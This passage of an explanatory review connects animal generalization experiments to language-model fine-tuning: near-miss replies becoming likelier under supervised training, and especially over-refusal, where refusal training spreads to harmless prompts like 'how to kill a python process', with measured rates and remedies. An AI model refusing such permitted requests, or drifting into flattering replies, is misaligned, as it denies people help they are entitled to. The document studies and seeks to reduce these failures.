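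Other researchers did find a shift with tilted lines. Results with sound were also mixed. Pierrel and Sherman found a shift in rats trained on tones, but Jenkins and Harrison found none in pigeons. Gray warns that journals rarely report failures to find a shift, so nobody can tell how many there have been. The lines in his own test were 15 degrees apart, so he could have missed a shift of a few degrees.

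The evidence on long training conflicts. Terrace found in 1966 that all four of his pigeons showed peak shift after 30 sessions, two did after 45, and only one did after 60. Hearst trained pigeons on line tilts for a long time and still found both contrast and peak shift (*Contrast and Stimulus Generalization Following Prolonged Discrimination Training*, 1971). According to the Behaviorist Book Club's summary of a 1973 experiment by Dukhayyil and a colleague, some birds with a great deal of extra training showed the shift and others didn't. Neither the amount of training nor the rate of pecking at the trained color just before the test predicted which birds would show it.

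Yarczower and Curto noticed in *Stimulus Control in Pigeons After Extended Discriminative Training* that, across the earlier studies, the shift remained where contrast did and weakened or disappeared where contrast had faded. Gray's birds are an exception, since they showed contrast without a shift.

Yarczower and Curto also measured inhibition more directly. They rewarded pigeons for pecking a green key and gave them nothing for pecking a dark key with a white line. In the tests, they laid the line over the green key and measured how much pecking dropped, compared with birds that had never seen the line in training. The line's effect was clearest after one session, in which the birds saw it for only five minutes in total. By 60 sessions, the difference between the groups had shrunk, while the curve for color had grown steeper.

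Fading inhibition would explain Terrace's result. If the inhibition's height in the example with an S− of 560 drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the peak moves back from 542 to 548. But Yarczower and Curto's comparison became harder to interpret over time, because the untrained birds also began to peck less when the unfamiliar line appeared. Peak shift may be a feature of incomplete learning, but only in some settings, and more training does not reliably remove it.

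### People who infer a rule

The pigeons' curves turn down at the extremes, but people's often don't. Livesey and McLaren note that in most human experiments on simple qualities such as brightness, pitch or weight, people sorted signals more accurately the farther they were from the trained ones, all the way to the end of the range. Someone who has worked out that "the greener ones go on the left" finds the greenest square the easiest to sort, even if it looks nothing like the squares in training.

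Livesey and McLaren tried to keep people from finding such a rule. They asked 32 participants to sort two very similar greens, one slightly yellower and one slightly bluer, by pressing one of two keys. Unrelated patterns appeared between the greens so that nobody could compare them directly. By the end of training, participants sorted the greens correctly about two thirds of the time. The researchers then tested the participants, without feedback, on 15 colors from greenish yellow to greenish blue.

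At first, accuracy was highest a little beyond the trained greens and lower at the extremes, as in pigeons. Later in the test, accuracy kept rising out to the extremes, probably because people had learned from the wider range of test colors how the trained greens differed. A second experiment supported this explanation. Participants who could not put the difference into words showed the early peak shift, while for those who had noticed it during training, accuracy rose steadily out to the extremes from the start of the test.

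Lee and Livesey tested whether people who already knew the rule could show a peak shift. In two experiments, 279 students learned which of two fictional artists had made each picture. Each picture had nine circles, and one artist's circles were slightly bluer and, for example, larger than the other's. The researchers told some students that color would be the more helpful clue and others that size would be. After 120 training trials with feedback, the students sorted 80 test pictures without feedback, including some much more extreme than any they had seen. They also rated how typical each picture was of the artist they had chosen.

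Half the test pictures varied in color and half in size. The clue that the students had learned to use was always available to one group but was useless to the other on half the trials. For example, a student in the second group who relied on color would see some pictures whose circles differed in size but had a hue midway between the two artists'. The researchers looked only at the trials on which the clue worked, to see whether the useless trials had disturbed the students' use of it. They excluded anyone who had missed the difference in training, forgotten the hint or learned too little, which left 95 students in the first group and 89 in the second.

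In the first group, accuracy rose toward the extremes. In the second, it rose from the trained pictures to slightly more extreme ones and then fell. The rise was clear, but the fall narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.037, against a required 0.033). Lee and Livesey later split the trials by whether the clue had worked on the previous trial. The fall was significant after trials on which the clue had been useless (p = 0.025), while after trials on which it had worked, the curve looked more like the first group's. They had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. Of the 89 students, 77 could still pick out the correct rule afterwards, so most of them had learned it.

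The students rated the extreme pictures the least typical, and those in the first group also sorted them the most accurately. The typicality ratings help to rule out the possibility that a steadily rising curve could be a peak shift so broad that the test never reached the downturn, because the students should then have found the extreme pictures typical. They were evidently applying a relation rather than judging likeness.

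The second group's results are harder to interpret. They fit the idea that people learn both a rule and what the examples look like, and rely on appearance when the rule seems unreliable. But Lee and Livesey acknowledge that a more cautious rule, such as "small, but not too small", would produce the same curve. Accuracy in a two-way choice is also different from a rate of pecking, because a student can correctly attribute the bluest picture to an artist without showing any preference for very blue pictures.

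Alcalá, Lee and Urcelay (2026), in *When time matters*, describe an earlier study that comes closer to a preference. People learned that one color predicted an event and a similar color did not, then said how strongly they expected the event after other colors. Some followed the rule "the greener the color, the more likely the event", while others went by resemblance to the trained color. The two kinds of learner can be indistinguishable in training but differ greatly at extreme colors. In the example with an S− of 560, a learner who goes by resemblance hardly responds at 500 nanometers, while one who has inferred "the greener, the better" responds there at least as strongly as at 540. Similarly, a language model trained to prefer warm replies to blunt ones might write replies only a little warmer than the warmest it was shown, or it might become effusive.

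An S− on each side of the S+ should prevent both outcomes. In Spence's account, the two inhibition curves shift the peak equally in opposite directions, so it stays at the S+. The reverse arrangement was used in an experiment whose abstract the Behaviorist Book Club reproduces. Pigeons earned food at 540 and 580 nanometers but not at 560. Their responding had two peaks, each shifted outward from a rewarded color, away from 560.

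Alcalá and colleagues tested 252 people with an S− on each side of the target color. Lightning usually followed an aqua rectangle but never followed a slightly greener or slightly bluer one. The rule "the greener, the more likely" therefore failed for the greener rectangle. The participants showed no peak shift. The equivalent in training a model to be warm would be to reject gushing replies as well as blunt ones.

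## Language models trained only on preferred replies

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good replies but doesn't penalize bad ones. Hong and colleagues ran a small experiment to see how this affects the bad replies. They trained OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen replies in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that pairs each chosen assistant reply with a rejected one. The log-probability of the rejected replies rose alongside that of the chosen ones, and the rejected replies were sometimes more likely than the chosen ones.

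The lack of a penalty for rejected replies, which Hong and colleagues blame, can't fully explain why those replies became more likely. Even without a penalty, softmax alone would have made them less likely, so training must also have raised their scores. The researchers' other observation, that the model was learning to write dialogue, fits better. A rejected reply is still an assistant's answer to a user, so whatever makes a model write more like an assistant makes both preferred and rejected replies more likely.

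### A penalty for the rejected reply

Hong and colleagues responded with a method called odds ratio preference optimization, or ORPO. It keeps supervised fine-tuning on the chosen reply and adds a penalty that depends on the rejected one:

loss = supervised loss − λ × log σ(log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)])

The odds of a reply are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike DPO, the method needs no frozen copy of the model.

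Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen reply and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.51. If training raises P to 0.6 for the chosen reply and 0.5 for the rejected one, the ratio is still 1.5 and the penalty doesn't change. If P rises to 0.6 for the chosen reply but stays at 0.4 for the rejected one, the ratio grows to 2.25 and the penalty drops to 0.37.

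The penalty is light. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that setting, holding the rejected reply at 0.4 lowers the loss by only about 0.014, while raising the chosen reply from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the supervised part of the loss by 0.18 per token. The penalty also pushes less as the model comes to favor the chosen reply, because its push is proportional to 1/(1 + ratio), which is 0.4 at a ratio of 1.5 and 0.1 at a ratio of 9.

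The researchers also used ORPO to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on another set of paired replies, UltraFeedback. GPT-4 preferred Phi-2's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 72% of the time after ORPO, compared with 48% after supervised fine-tuning and 51% after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. These figures measure overall quality, not how often each version still wrote the kind of reply that people had rejected.

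### One training step, term by term

Ren and Sutherland derived a formula that explains how training on one reply can raise another. They introduce it with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. After one training step on an image x_u with the correct label y_u, the prediction for some other image x_o changes by

change in log p(y | x_o) = −η × A(x_o) × K(x_o, x_u) × G(x_u, y_u)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The formula is an approximation that works when the step is small.

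How does training the network on an image of a 4 affect its prediction for an image of a 9?

G is the gap between the network's prediction for the 4 and the correct answer. If the network gives the label "4" a probability of 50%, the step raises the score of "4" by 0.5 and lowers the other labels' scores by their probabilities, which also add up to 0.5. These changes get smaller as the prediction gets closer to the correct answer.

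K is the gradient similarity between the two images. It has one entry for every pairing of a score for the 4 with a score for the 9. Each entry is the sum, over all the network's parameters, of the parameter's effect on the first score times its effect on the second. The entry is large when the same parameters affect both scores in the same way.

A keeps the probabilities summing to one. It subtracts the average change in score, weighted by the current probabilities, from each label's change.

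The table shows an invented example that treats the other eight digits as one label. The learning rate is 0.1, and K is 0.6 between scores for the same label and zero otherwise.

| Label | Push from the 4 (−G) | Change in score for the 9 | Change in log-probability | Probability for the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | +0.5 | +0.030 | +0.038 | 20% → 20.8% |
| "9" | −0.3 | −0.018 | −0.010 | 70% → 69.3% |
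| Other | −0.2 | −0.012 | −0.004 | 10% → 10.0% |

Training the network on an image of a 4 made it slightly more likely to call a 9 a 4. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, these effects accumulated until the network gave 9 a noticeably high probability when shown a 4. It also mixed up 5 with 3 and 8 with 5. A training step on a 4 hardly changed the prediction for a 0, which looks quite different. Ren (2025) adds in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, that the mix-ups gradually disappeared toward the end of training.

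For a language model, K depends on both the prompts and the replies, and the formula sums the effects of every token in the training reply. This works because, in supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens rather than from its own output. The formula also covers DPO, where lowering the probability of an already unlikely rejected reply can cause what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

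K is hard to calculate for large models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the full calculation as infeasible at 7 billion parameters and applies the formula only to the first token of a reply.

The formula covers a single step, and K can change as training alters the parameters. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that K changes in size as language models are fine-tuned but keeps almost the same pattern, with a cosine similarity to its starting value above 0.99 (where 1 means an identical pattern). Replies that are similar for the model at the start of fine-tuning should therefore still be similar at the end.

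### A hundred replies

A second invented example shows how training can first raise the probability of a near miss and later lower it. A model has 100 possible replies to a prompt, each with a probability of 1%. The good reply and one near miss share a feature, such as opening with reassurance. The good reply also has a feature that the near miss lacks, such as honest advice. The other 98 replies have neither feature.

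Each feature has a weight that starts at zero, and a reply's score is the sum of its features' weights. Training on the good reply with a step size of 1 raises each feature's weight by one minus the model's current probability of giving a reply with that feature. The first step raises the shared feature's weight by 0.98 and the other feature's by 0.99. The good reply then scores 1.97, the near miss 0.98 and the rest zero.

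| Step | Good reply | Near miss | Each other reply | Near miss: gain from its score | Near miss: loss from softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% | | |
| 1 | 6.7% | 2.5% | 0.93% | +0.98 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 30% | 4.4% | 0.67% | +0.91 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 61% | 4.5% | 0.35% | +0.65 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 76% | 3.7% | 0.21% | +0.34 | −0.52 |

The last two columns add up to the change in the near miss's log-probability. Early on, the shared feature raises the near miss's score a lot, and softmax takes little away because the good reply is still rare. By the fourth step, the model usually gives the good reply, so the shared feature adds less to the near miss's score, and softmax takes more away from every other reply as the good reply's share grows. The near miss then falls slowly, and after eight steps, with the good reply at 90%, it is still at 2.3%, more than twice its starting probability.

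The good reply becomes more likely than the near miss at the first step, 2.7 times as likely after one step and 20 times as likely after four. This difference comes entirely from the good reply's own feature. Without it, both replies would rise toward 50% and remain equally likely, however many positive examples were added. The pigeons that always heard the tone while the key was lit had a similar problem, since nothing in their training showed which of the two mattered.

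### Which replies rose and which fell

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on language models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on the preferred replies from 5,000 examples, drawn from HH-RLHF in some runs and UltraFeedback in others. Training lasted several epochs, or full passes through the examples. After every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of up to 14 types of reply to 500 of the training prompts.

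| Type of reply | Average log-probability during training |
|---|---|
| Preferred reply to the prompt | Rises throughout |
| Preferred reply to another training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| Rejected reply to the prompt | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT paraphrase of the preferred reply | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Preferred reply to a prompt outside the training set | Rises slightly, then falls |
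| Unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Scrambled words | Falls throughout |

Most of this matches the near miss in the invented example. Rejected replies, paraphrases and unrelated sentences are all ordinary English, so learning the preferred reply also makes them more likely, until softmax outweighs this effect. Scrambled words get almost no such boost because they have so little in common with the preferred reply, even when they are the same words in a different order.

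The probability of the rejected replies later fell, but so did that of good paraphrases of the preferred reply. Both fell because training was concentrating probability on one exact wording, so the fall doesn't show that the models had learned what was wrong with the rejected replies.

A comparison with the model's original replies gives better evidence that the effect on similar replies depends on what the model trains on. During fine-tuning, the log-probability of the reply each model had originally given fell. On HH-RLHF, the log-probability of paraphrases of the preferred reply fell more slowly than that of the original reply, while that of paraphrases of the rejected reply fell about as fast. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on the rejected replies instead, the pattern reversed.

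The effect also seems to weaken gradually as text becomes less similar to the training replies, as in a generalization gradient. The probability of unrelated English sentences began to fall sooner than that of preferred replies to outside prompts. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the unrelated sentences being mostly descriptions, while the outside replies, like the training replies, were parts of conversations. These results fit the formula, but Ren and Sutherland judged similarity by what the replies looked like and did not calculate K, the formula's similarity term, for each pair, so the results don't test that term independently.

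Hong and colleagues reported only a rise in the likelihood of the rejected replies, which may correspond to the early part of Ren and Sutherland's curves. The later fall in those curves may depend on repeated training on the same 5,000 examples, since repetition favors memorizing exact wordings. A developer who goes through a large dataset only once might stop while near misses are still more likely than before training.

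Both experiments measured the log-probability of stored replies, not how often a model misbehaves. A model would practically never write most of these replies word for word. If a reply's log-probability rises from −180 to −150, the reply becomes about ten trillion times as likely, but its probability is still only about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

A stored reply can even become more likely while the behavior it shows becomes rarer. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, five of them flattering. Training raises the log-probability of each of the 95 ordinary tokens by 0.1 and lowers that of each flattering token by 1. The log-probability of the whole reply rises by 4.5, so the reply becomes about 90 times as likely. Yet given the text before each flattering token, the model is now less than half as likely to choose that token.

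### Answers to the wrong question

The oddest result in the table is that replies to other training prompts became steadily more likely. For example, a model became more likely to answer a question about removing the smell of cigarettes from a room with a training reply about the next month's video game releases, even though no training example paired the two.

Ren and Sutherland explain that a preferred reply to a different training question becomes more likely as an answer to the cigarette question for two reasons. Its probability rises a little when the model learns the correct answer to the cigarette question, as it would for any English text. It rises much more when the model learns the reply as the answer to its own question, because that step trains exactly the same words. Preferred replies from outside the training set get only the smaller increase, and their probability soon fell.

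This may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. In an example from Ren's thesis, a user asks for code to calculate the F1 score, a statistic, with the programming library scikit-learn. The model calls a function named "fscore", which the library doesn't contain. The name could have come from forum posts that discuss F1 scores informally. Two answers should influence each other more when their questions are alike, so Ren suggests that more explicit prompts, such as prompts that separate working code from casual discussion, might reduce these errors.

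Ren calls the explanation hypothetical and says that other hallucinations may have other causes. The experiment showed only that the log-probability of the wrong answers rose, not that models gave those answers. Still, it points to a risk that rejecting bad replies might not remove, because the answer about video games is a good reply that the model learned from a positive example and is bad only as a reply to the wrong question.

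### Larger models and what they treat as similar

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested Mistral-7B, a larger model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on up to 6,615 grade-school science questions paired with correct answers, such as "Which substance is a compound?" with "table salt." Then they measured the likelihood it assigned to several kinds of answer to questions it hadn't trained on.

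Correct answers became more likely. Text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", became less likely. The probability of the most likely wrong answers (those comparable to "salt water" in the compound question) fell only a little. The model's accuracy rose from 60% to 66%.

Training only on correct answers therefore did not raise the near misses, as it had in Hong and colleagues' pilot, but it hardly reduced them either. This looks like the third step of the 100-reply example, where the pull from the shared feature and the loss from softmax nearly cancel. The difference from the pilot may have little to do with model size. The science answers are only a few words long, so the model had no conversational style to learn that could have raised right and wrong answers together.

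Hamdan and Yuret also trained a copy of the model to imitate wrong answers. Wrong answers to new questions became much more likely, and answers taken from other science questions became somewhat more likely. Correct answers became less likely, even though the fine-tuning had included none. "Table salt" and "salt water" have the same topic and nearly the same wording, so the training's effect on other answers must have depended partly on whether they were right.

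A direct measurement of gradients points to a more superficial influence, the format of the answer. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, took questions from five tests, including trivia, mathematics and science, and put each set into seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four options, and a structured data format called JSON. They then used cosine similarity to compare the directions of the training steps for different examples. It is 1 when two steps move the parameters in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated.

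Examples from different tests with the same kind of answer format had a similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise in the individual examples. Examples from the same test in two different kinds of format had a similarity of about zero. This held on average across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the ordering was the same from the earliest stages of pretraining through preference training. Kim and colleagues left out the parameters tied directly to individual tokens, so shared answer words like "A" or "True" can't explain the result.

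Ren and Sutherland had seen a hint of this in their own models, which usually assigned higher probabilities to paraphrases that kept the form of a reply but changed its meaning than to ones that kept the meaning but changed the words. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier search of ordinary training data for examples whose gradients matched those of harmful data, which turned up lists, bullet points and math questions.

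The two newer studies are compatible. Hamdan and Yuret found a difference between right and wrong answers within one format, which Kim and colleagues didn't test because they compared formats and tasks. Format may determine which replies' probabilities a training step can change, while content affects whether those probabilities rise or fall. Most answers in Kim and colleagues' tests were only a letter or a word, so it is uncertain how far this applies to paragraphs of advice.

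If it does apply, a warm, honest reply and a flattering one are probably close for the model, since both are a few friendly sentences. The same honest advice as a bulleted list might be much farther away, even though a person would consider it a better match for the honest reply. A developer who looks for near misses only among replies with similar meaning could overlook the ones training is most likely to strengthen.

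## Refusal training that spreads to harmless requests

A language model trained to refuse requests for help with violence may also refuse to answer "How to kill a python process" because it contains "how to kill", even though the programmer is only asking how to stop a program. Researchers call this over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It is the closest parallel in language models to the pigeon experiments on color, with refusals corresponding to pecks and prompts to colors.

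The example comes from *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, in which Lu and colleagues at Huawei study how refusals spread and how to stop them. They measured over-refusal with five sets of look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that seem harmful. People wrote the 250 look-alikes in XSTest, and experts checked them. Language models or other automated tools helped write the other four sets, which are OKTest (300 prompts), CoCoNot (379), OR-Bench (1,319) and PHTest (3,269). A program counts refusals by searching each reply for phrases such as "I cannot".

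### Refusal rates that rise together

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions with normal answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. As training went on, the models refused both harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes more often. By the end, they responded safely to 72%, 95% and 93% of harmful prompts, respectively, but also refused 27%, 34% and 21% of XSTest's look-alikes.

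The tendency to refuse can grow before a model refuses anything. To track it, the researchers added up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases after three prompts. One was about what happens when a hurricane forms, one about how to eliminate jobs at a company, and one about "terminating" people the user dislikes. In the smallest model, the total for the hurricane prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. In the two larger models, that total changed little, while the totals for the other two prompts rose and fell together. The list includes both "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill this request", so the total counts some replies twice and is only a rough measure.

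Lu and colleagues also estimated gradient similarity for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. To make the values comparable, they divided each one by a prompt's similarity to itself. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high throughout training. Training on each refusal of a harmful prompt could therefore also affect the replies to look-alikes, and the ordinary examples did not weaken this link.

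This measure gives the size of the influence but not its direction. The rising refusal rates show that the replies moved toward refusal. The look-alikes were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another, so part of the look-alikes' high similarity to harmful prompts may have nothing to do with seeming harmful.

### A generalization gradient for refusal

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how refusals decrease as prompts become less like the harmful training prompts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help getting documents out of one "legally and securely". GPT-4o then wrote three versions, each less like the harmless prompt than the last.

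The researchers tested a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to refuse very little. They fine-tuned it once on refusals alone and once on a mix in which refusals had 20% of the weight in the loss and normal answers to ordinary prompts had 80%.

| Harmless test prompt | Refused before training | After refusals alone | After refusals and normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71% |
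| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 71% |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Any details may be dropped | 2.0% | 96% | 45% |

Training on refusals alone gave a nearly flat curve, like that of the pigeons that heard the tone whenever pecking could earn food. The model had no examples of when to do anything but refuse. Adding normal answers to the training made the curve slope, much as periods of silence did for the pigeons, but the model still refused most of the harmless requests that were closest to harmful ones.

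The rewritten prompts also became vaguer, so similarity wasn't the only thing that changed. A test on Llama 2 gives separate support for the role of similarity. The model's internal representations of ordinary user questions were closer to those of the cleaned-up training prompts when it refused the question than when it answered.

### Separating the prompts before teaching refusal

Lu and colleagues propose adding a short stage before refusal training, called contrastive refinement, that uses XSTest's 250 look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts. The model reads a batch containing both kinds of prompt. The researchers take each prompt's representation, the list of numbers that encodes it at a middle layer of the network, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair.

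The loss pulls two prompts of the same kind together until their similarity reaches 0.75, and pushes two of different kinds apart until theirs drops to 0.25. If the python question and a request for help with a murder start at 0.9, the loss pushes them apart strongly. It would push them weakly at 0.3 and not at all at 0.2. This stage changes only the layers up to the middle one and takes less than a minute of computing time. The refusal training then proceeds as before on the 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, which takes about 20 minutes.

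After the first stage, gradient similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was much lower, while the other similarities changed only slightly. Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that separating the representations must lower gradient similarity, but one step doesn't follow. They conclude that a quantity is below the similarity of the representations because it is below an upper limit at least as large as that similarity, but it could lie between the two. The measured drop is better evidence than the proof.

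The main part of this first stage teaches the model to distinguish two kinds of prompt without showing it how to reply to either. Under Shepard's account of generalization, telling the prompts apart shouldn't be enough to stop refusals from spreading to harmless requests. But Shepard's animals had to learn when to respond. A model without refusal training already answers the python question, so the first stage only has to keep later training from changing that.

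The researchers compared their method with refusal training alone and three other remedies. The simplest adds XSTest's look-alikes, with normal answers, to the training data. The other two, Surgical and SCANS, edit the model's internal activity to weaken refusals of harmless prompts. The table's third column averages the results on CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest. The knowledge score averages five multiple-choice tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each model's answers to those of the model with refusal training alone.

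| Model and method | XSTest refused | Other look-alikes refused | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Knowledge score | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | | | | | |
| Refusal training alone | 27% | 22.5% | 72% | 60.2% | 50.0% |
| Look-alikes answered | 25% | 22.5% | 77% | 60.2% | 50.1% |
| Surgical | 19% | 32.5% | 78% | 59.8% | 40.2% |
| SCANS | 17% | 12.5% | 65% | 59.2% | 47.0% |
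| Contrastive refinement | 2% | 11.8% | 81% | 58.8% | 51.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | |
| Refusal training alone | 34% | 28.0% | 95% | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| Look-alikes answered | 26% | 22.5% | 95% | 64.8% | 49.9% |
| Surgical | 7% | 12.0% | 93% | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| SCANS | 16% | 17.5% | 94% | 63.2% | 45.5% |
| Contrastive refinement | 7% | 12.0% | 94% | 67.0% | 45.8% |
| **LLaMA-3-8B** | | | | | |
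| Refusal training alone | 21% | 18.3% | 93% | 64.8% | 50.0% |
| Look-alikes answered | 16% | 18.3% | 91% | 64.6% | 49.7% |
| Surgical | 28% | 20.8% | 91% | 64.4% | 46.2% |
| SCANS | 16% | 11.8% | 88% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| Contrastive refinement | 7% | 8.5% | 91% | 61.2% | 46.0% |

The XSTest scores overstate how well contrastive refinement works, because it trained on those prompts. On the other sets, all three models still refused fewer harmless look-alike prompts with it than with refusal training alone, and safety dropped by at most two points. It did little or no better than the best competing method, but each competitor had a drawback. SCANS made the smallest model much less safe, and GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen2.5-7B's answers with Surgical to be very poor. Contrastive refinement also lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score on the knowledge tests by 3.6 points.

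Lu and colleagues' figures for the smallest model are not entirely consistent. After contrastive refinement, it refused 17% of OR-Bench prompts in the main comparison but 7% in a follow-up with the same settings. Some of its scores also changed by up to 12 points when they used GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 to judge its replies instead of searching for phrases. With either judge, contrastive refinement still led to the least over-refusal on four of the five sets.

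### Look-alikes with a different correct reply

A developer who wants a model to answer the python question can also add the question to the training data, with instructions for ending the process as the reply. This positive example also serves as a counterexample to refusing, because its prompt resembles a harmful one but has a different correct reply. The prompt therefore acts as the S− for refusal. Unlike a preference pair, the example contains no bad reply.

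In Lu and colleagues' experiment, adding such examples did not improve the average on the four other sets in two of the three models. Xue and colleagues found a much larger effect. They trained their modified Llama 3 on refusals plus either about 22,000 ordinary examples or 248 look-alikes, which they made by removing the harmful part of the training prompts.

| Prompts | Before training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 look-alikes |
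|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user questions refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Grade-school math problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard OR-Bench look-alikes refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful prompts not refused | 86% | 1.4% | 8% |

The 248 look-alikes prevented far more over-refusal than the 22,000 ordinary examples, even on math problems, which look nothing like them. As in the animal experiments, counterexamples closer to the trained signal narrowed the response more, and here the model also refused fewer harmful prompts. When the researchers trained on the vaguer rewrites instead, the model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary questions, up from 21%, while the share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse fell to about 4%.

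The amount and choice of look-alikes may explain why the two experiments disagree. XSTest's look-alikes made up at most about 1% of Lu and colleagues' training examples and were not matched to the harmful prompts in the same data. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the only examples with normal answers were look-alikes matched to the harmful prompts.

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies with a larger share of look-alikes. They trained three chat models to refuse 200 harmful prompts and to answer 200 ordinary prompts and 100 look-alikes normally. This simple mixture cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts from 74% to 34%, and of PHTest prompts from 45% to 9%, but Gemma-7B-it's refusals on OR-Bench rose from 38% to 42%.

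Contrastive refinement's advantage over normally answered look-alikes is not general. It beat the simple mixture in only 7 of 15 over-refusal comparisons and was less safe in all six safety comparisons. These models had already been trained to refuse before the experiment, whereas Lu and colleagues started with models that had not. Separating the prompts may work better before refusal has spread.

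Chen and colleagues also explain why some over-refusal can remain when every look-alike in the data has a correct answer. They follow the difference between two log-probabilities for a look-alike, that of a refusal and that of the helpful answer. After a small training step on harmful prompts, this difference changes by

change in [log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)] ≈ η × (s_refusal − s_helpful)

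where η is the learning rate. The term s_refusal is the gradient similarity between the harmful examples and the look-alike paired with a refusal, and s_helpful is the same with the look-alike's helpful answer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, s_refusal was larger, so training on harmful prompts shifted look-alikes toward refusal. Steps on different harmful prompts also pointed in similar directions and added up, probably because refusals are so repetitive. Normal answers to look-alikes have to work against this combined push.

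The paper's remedy, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the training steps on harmful prompts and removes them from the steps on harmless look-alikes. It also pushes apart the model's representations of the two kinds of prompt. GOAL had the lowest over-refusal, or tied for it, in 13 of the 15 comparisons and was at least as safe as the simple mixture. Llama-2-13B-Chat refused 27% of hard OR-Bench prompts when trained with GOAL, compared with 41% when trained with the mixture.

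### Refusals without the stock sentence

If repetitive refusals spread easily, more varied ones should spread less. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested a similar idea by splitting refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, in which the refusals contained the stock sentence, the reason or both. No version of the training data had added look-alikes.

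Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless look-alikes after training on both the stock sentence and the reasons, and 71% after training on the reasons alone. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 49% and 75%. Moving the stock sentence from the beginning of the reply to the end raised Llama's rate from 39% to 60%. On two sets of harmful prompts, Llama complied with 2% of each after training on both parts. After training on the reasons alone, it complied with 2% of the first set and 6% of the second.

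The content of the reasons also mattered. Llama answered 80% of the look-alikes when the reasons named the requested act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior". A stock apology fits any harmful prompt, so a model can learn to produce it in response to a word like "kill". To give a specific reason, it has to use more of the prompt, and no such reason exists for refusing to end a Python process. Rewriting the positive examples can therefore reduce the spread without any new counterexamples.

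### Over-refusal in frontier models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives figures for much stronger ones. Anthropic tested them in seven languages on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. It ran each test both without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and with the one it uses on its website, claude.ai.

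| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Safe replies to harmful requests, no system prompt | Safe replies to harmful requests, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

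Over-refusal was rare, but these requests, which dealt with sensitive subjects, may be easier to recognize as harmless than prompts written to seem harmful. Even so, in all four models, the website's instructions made replies to harmful requests safer and increased refusals of harmless ones. Anthropic likewise found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also over-refused more.

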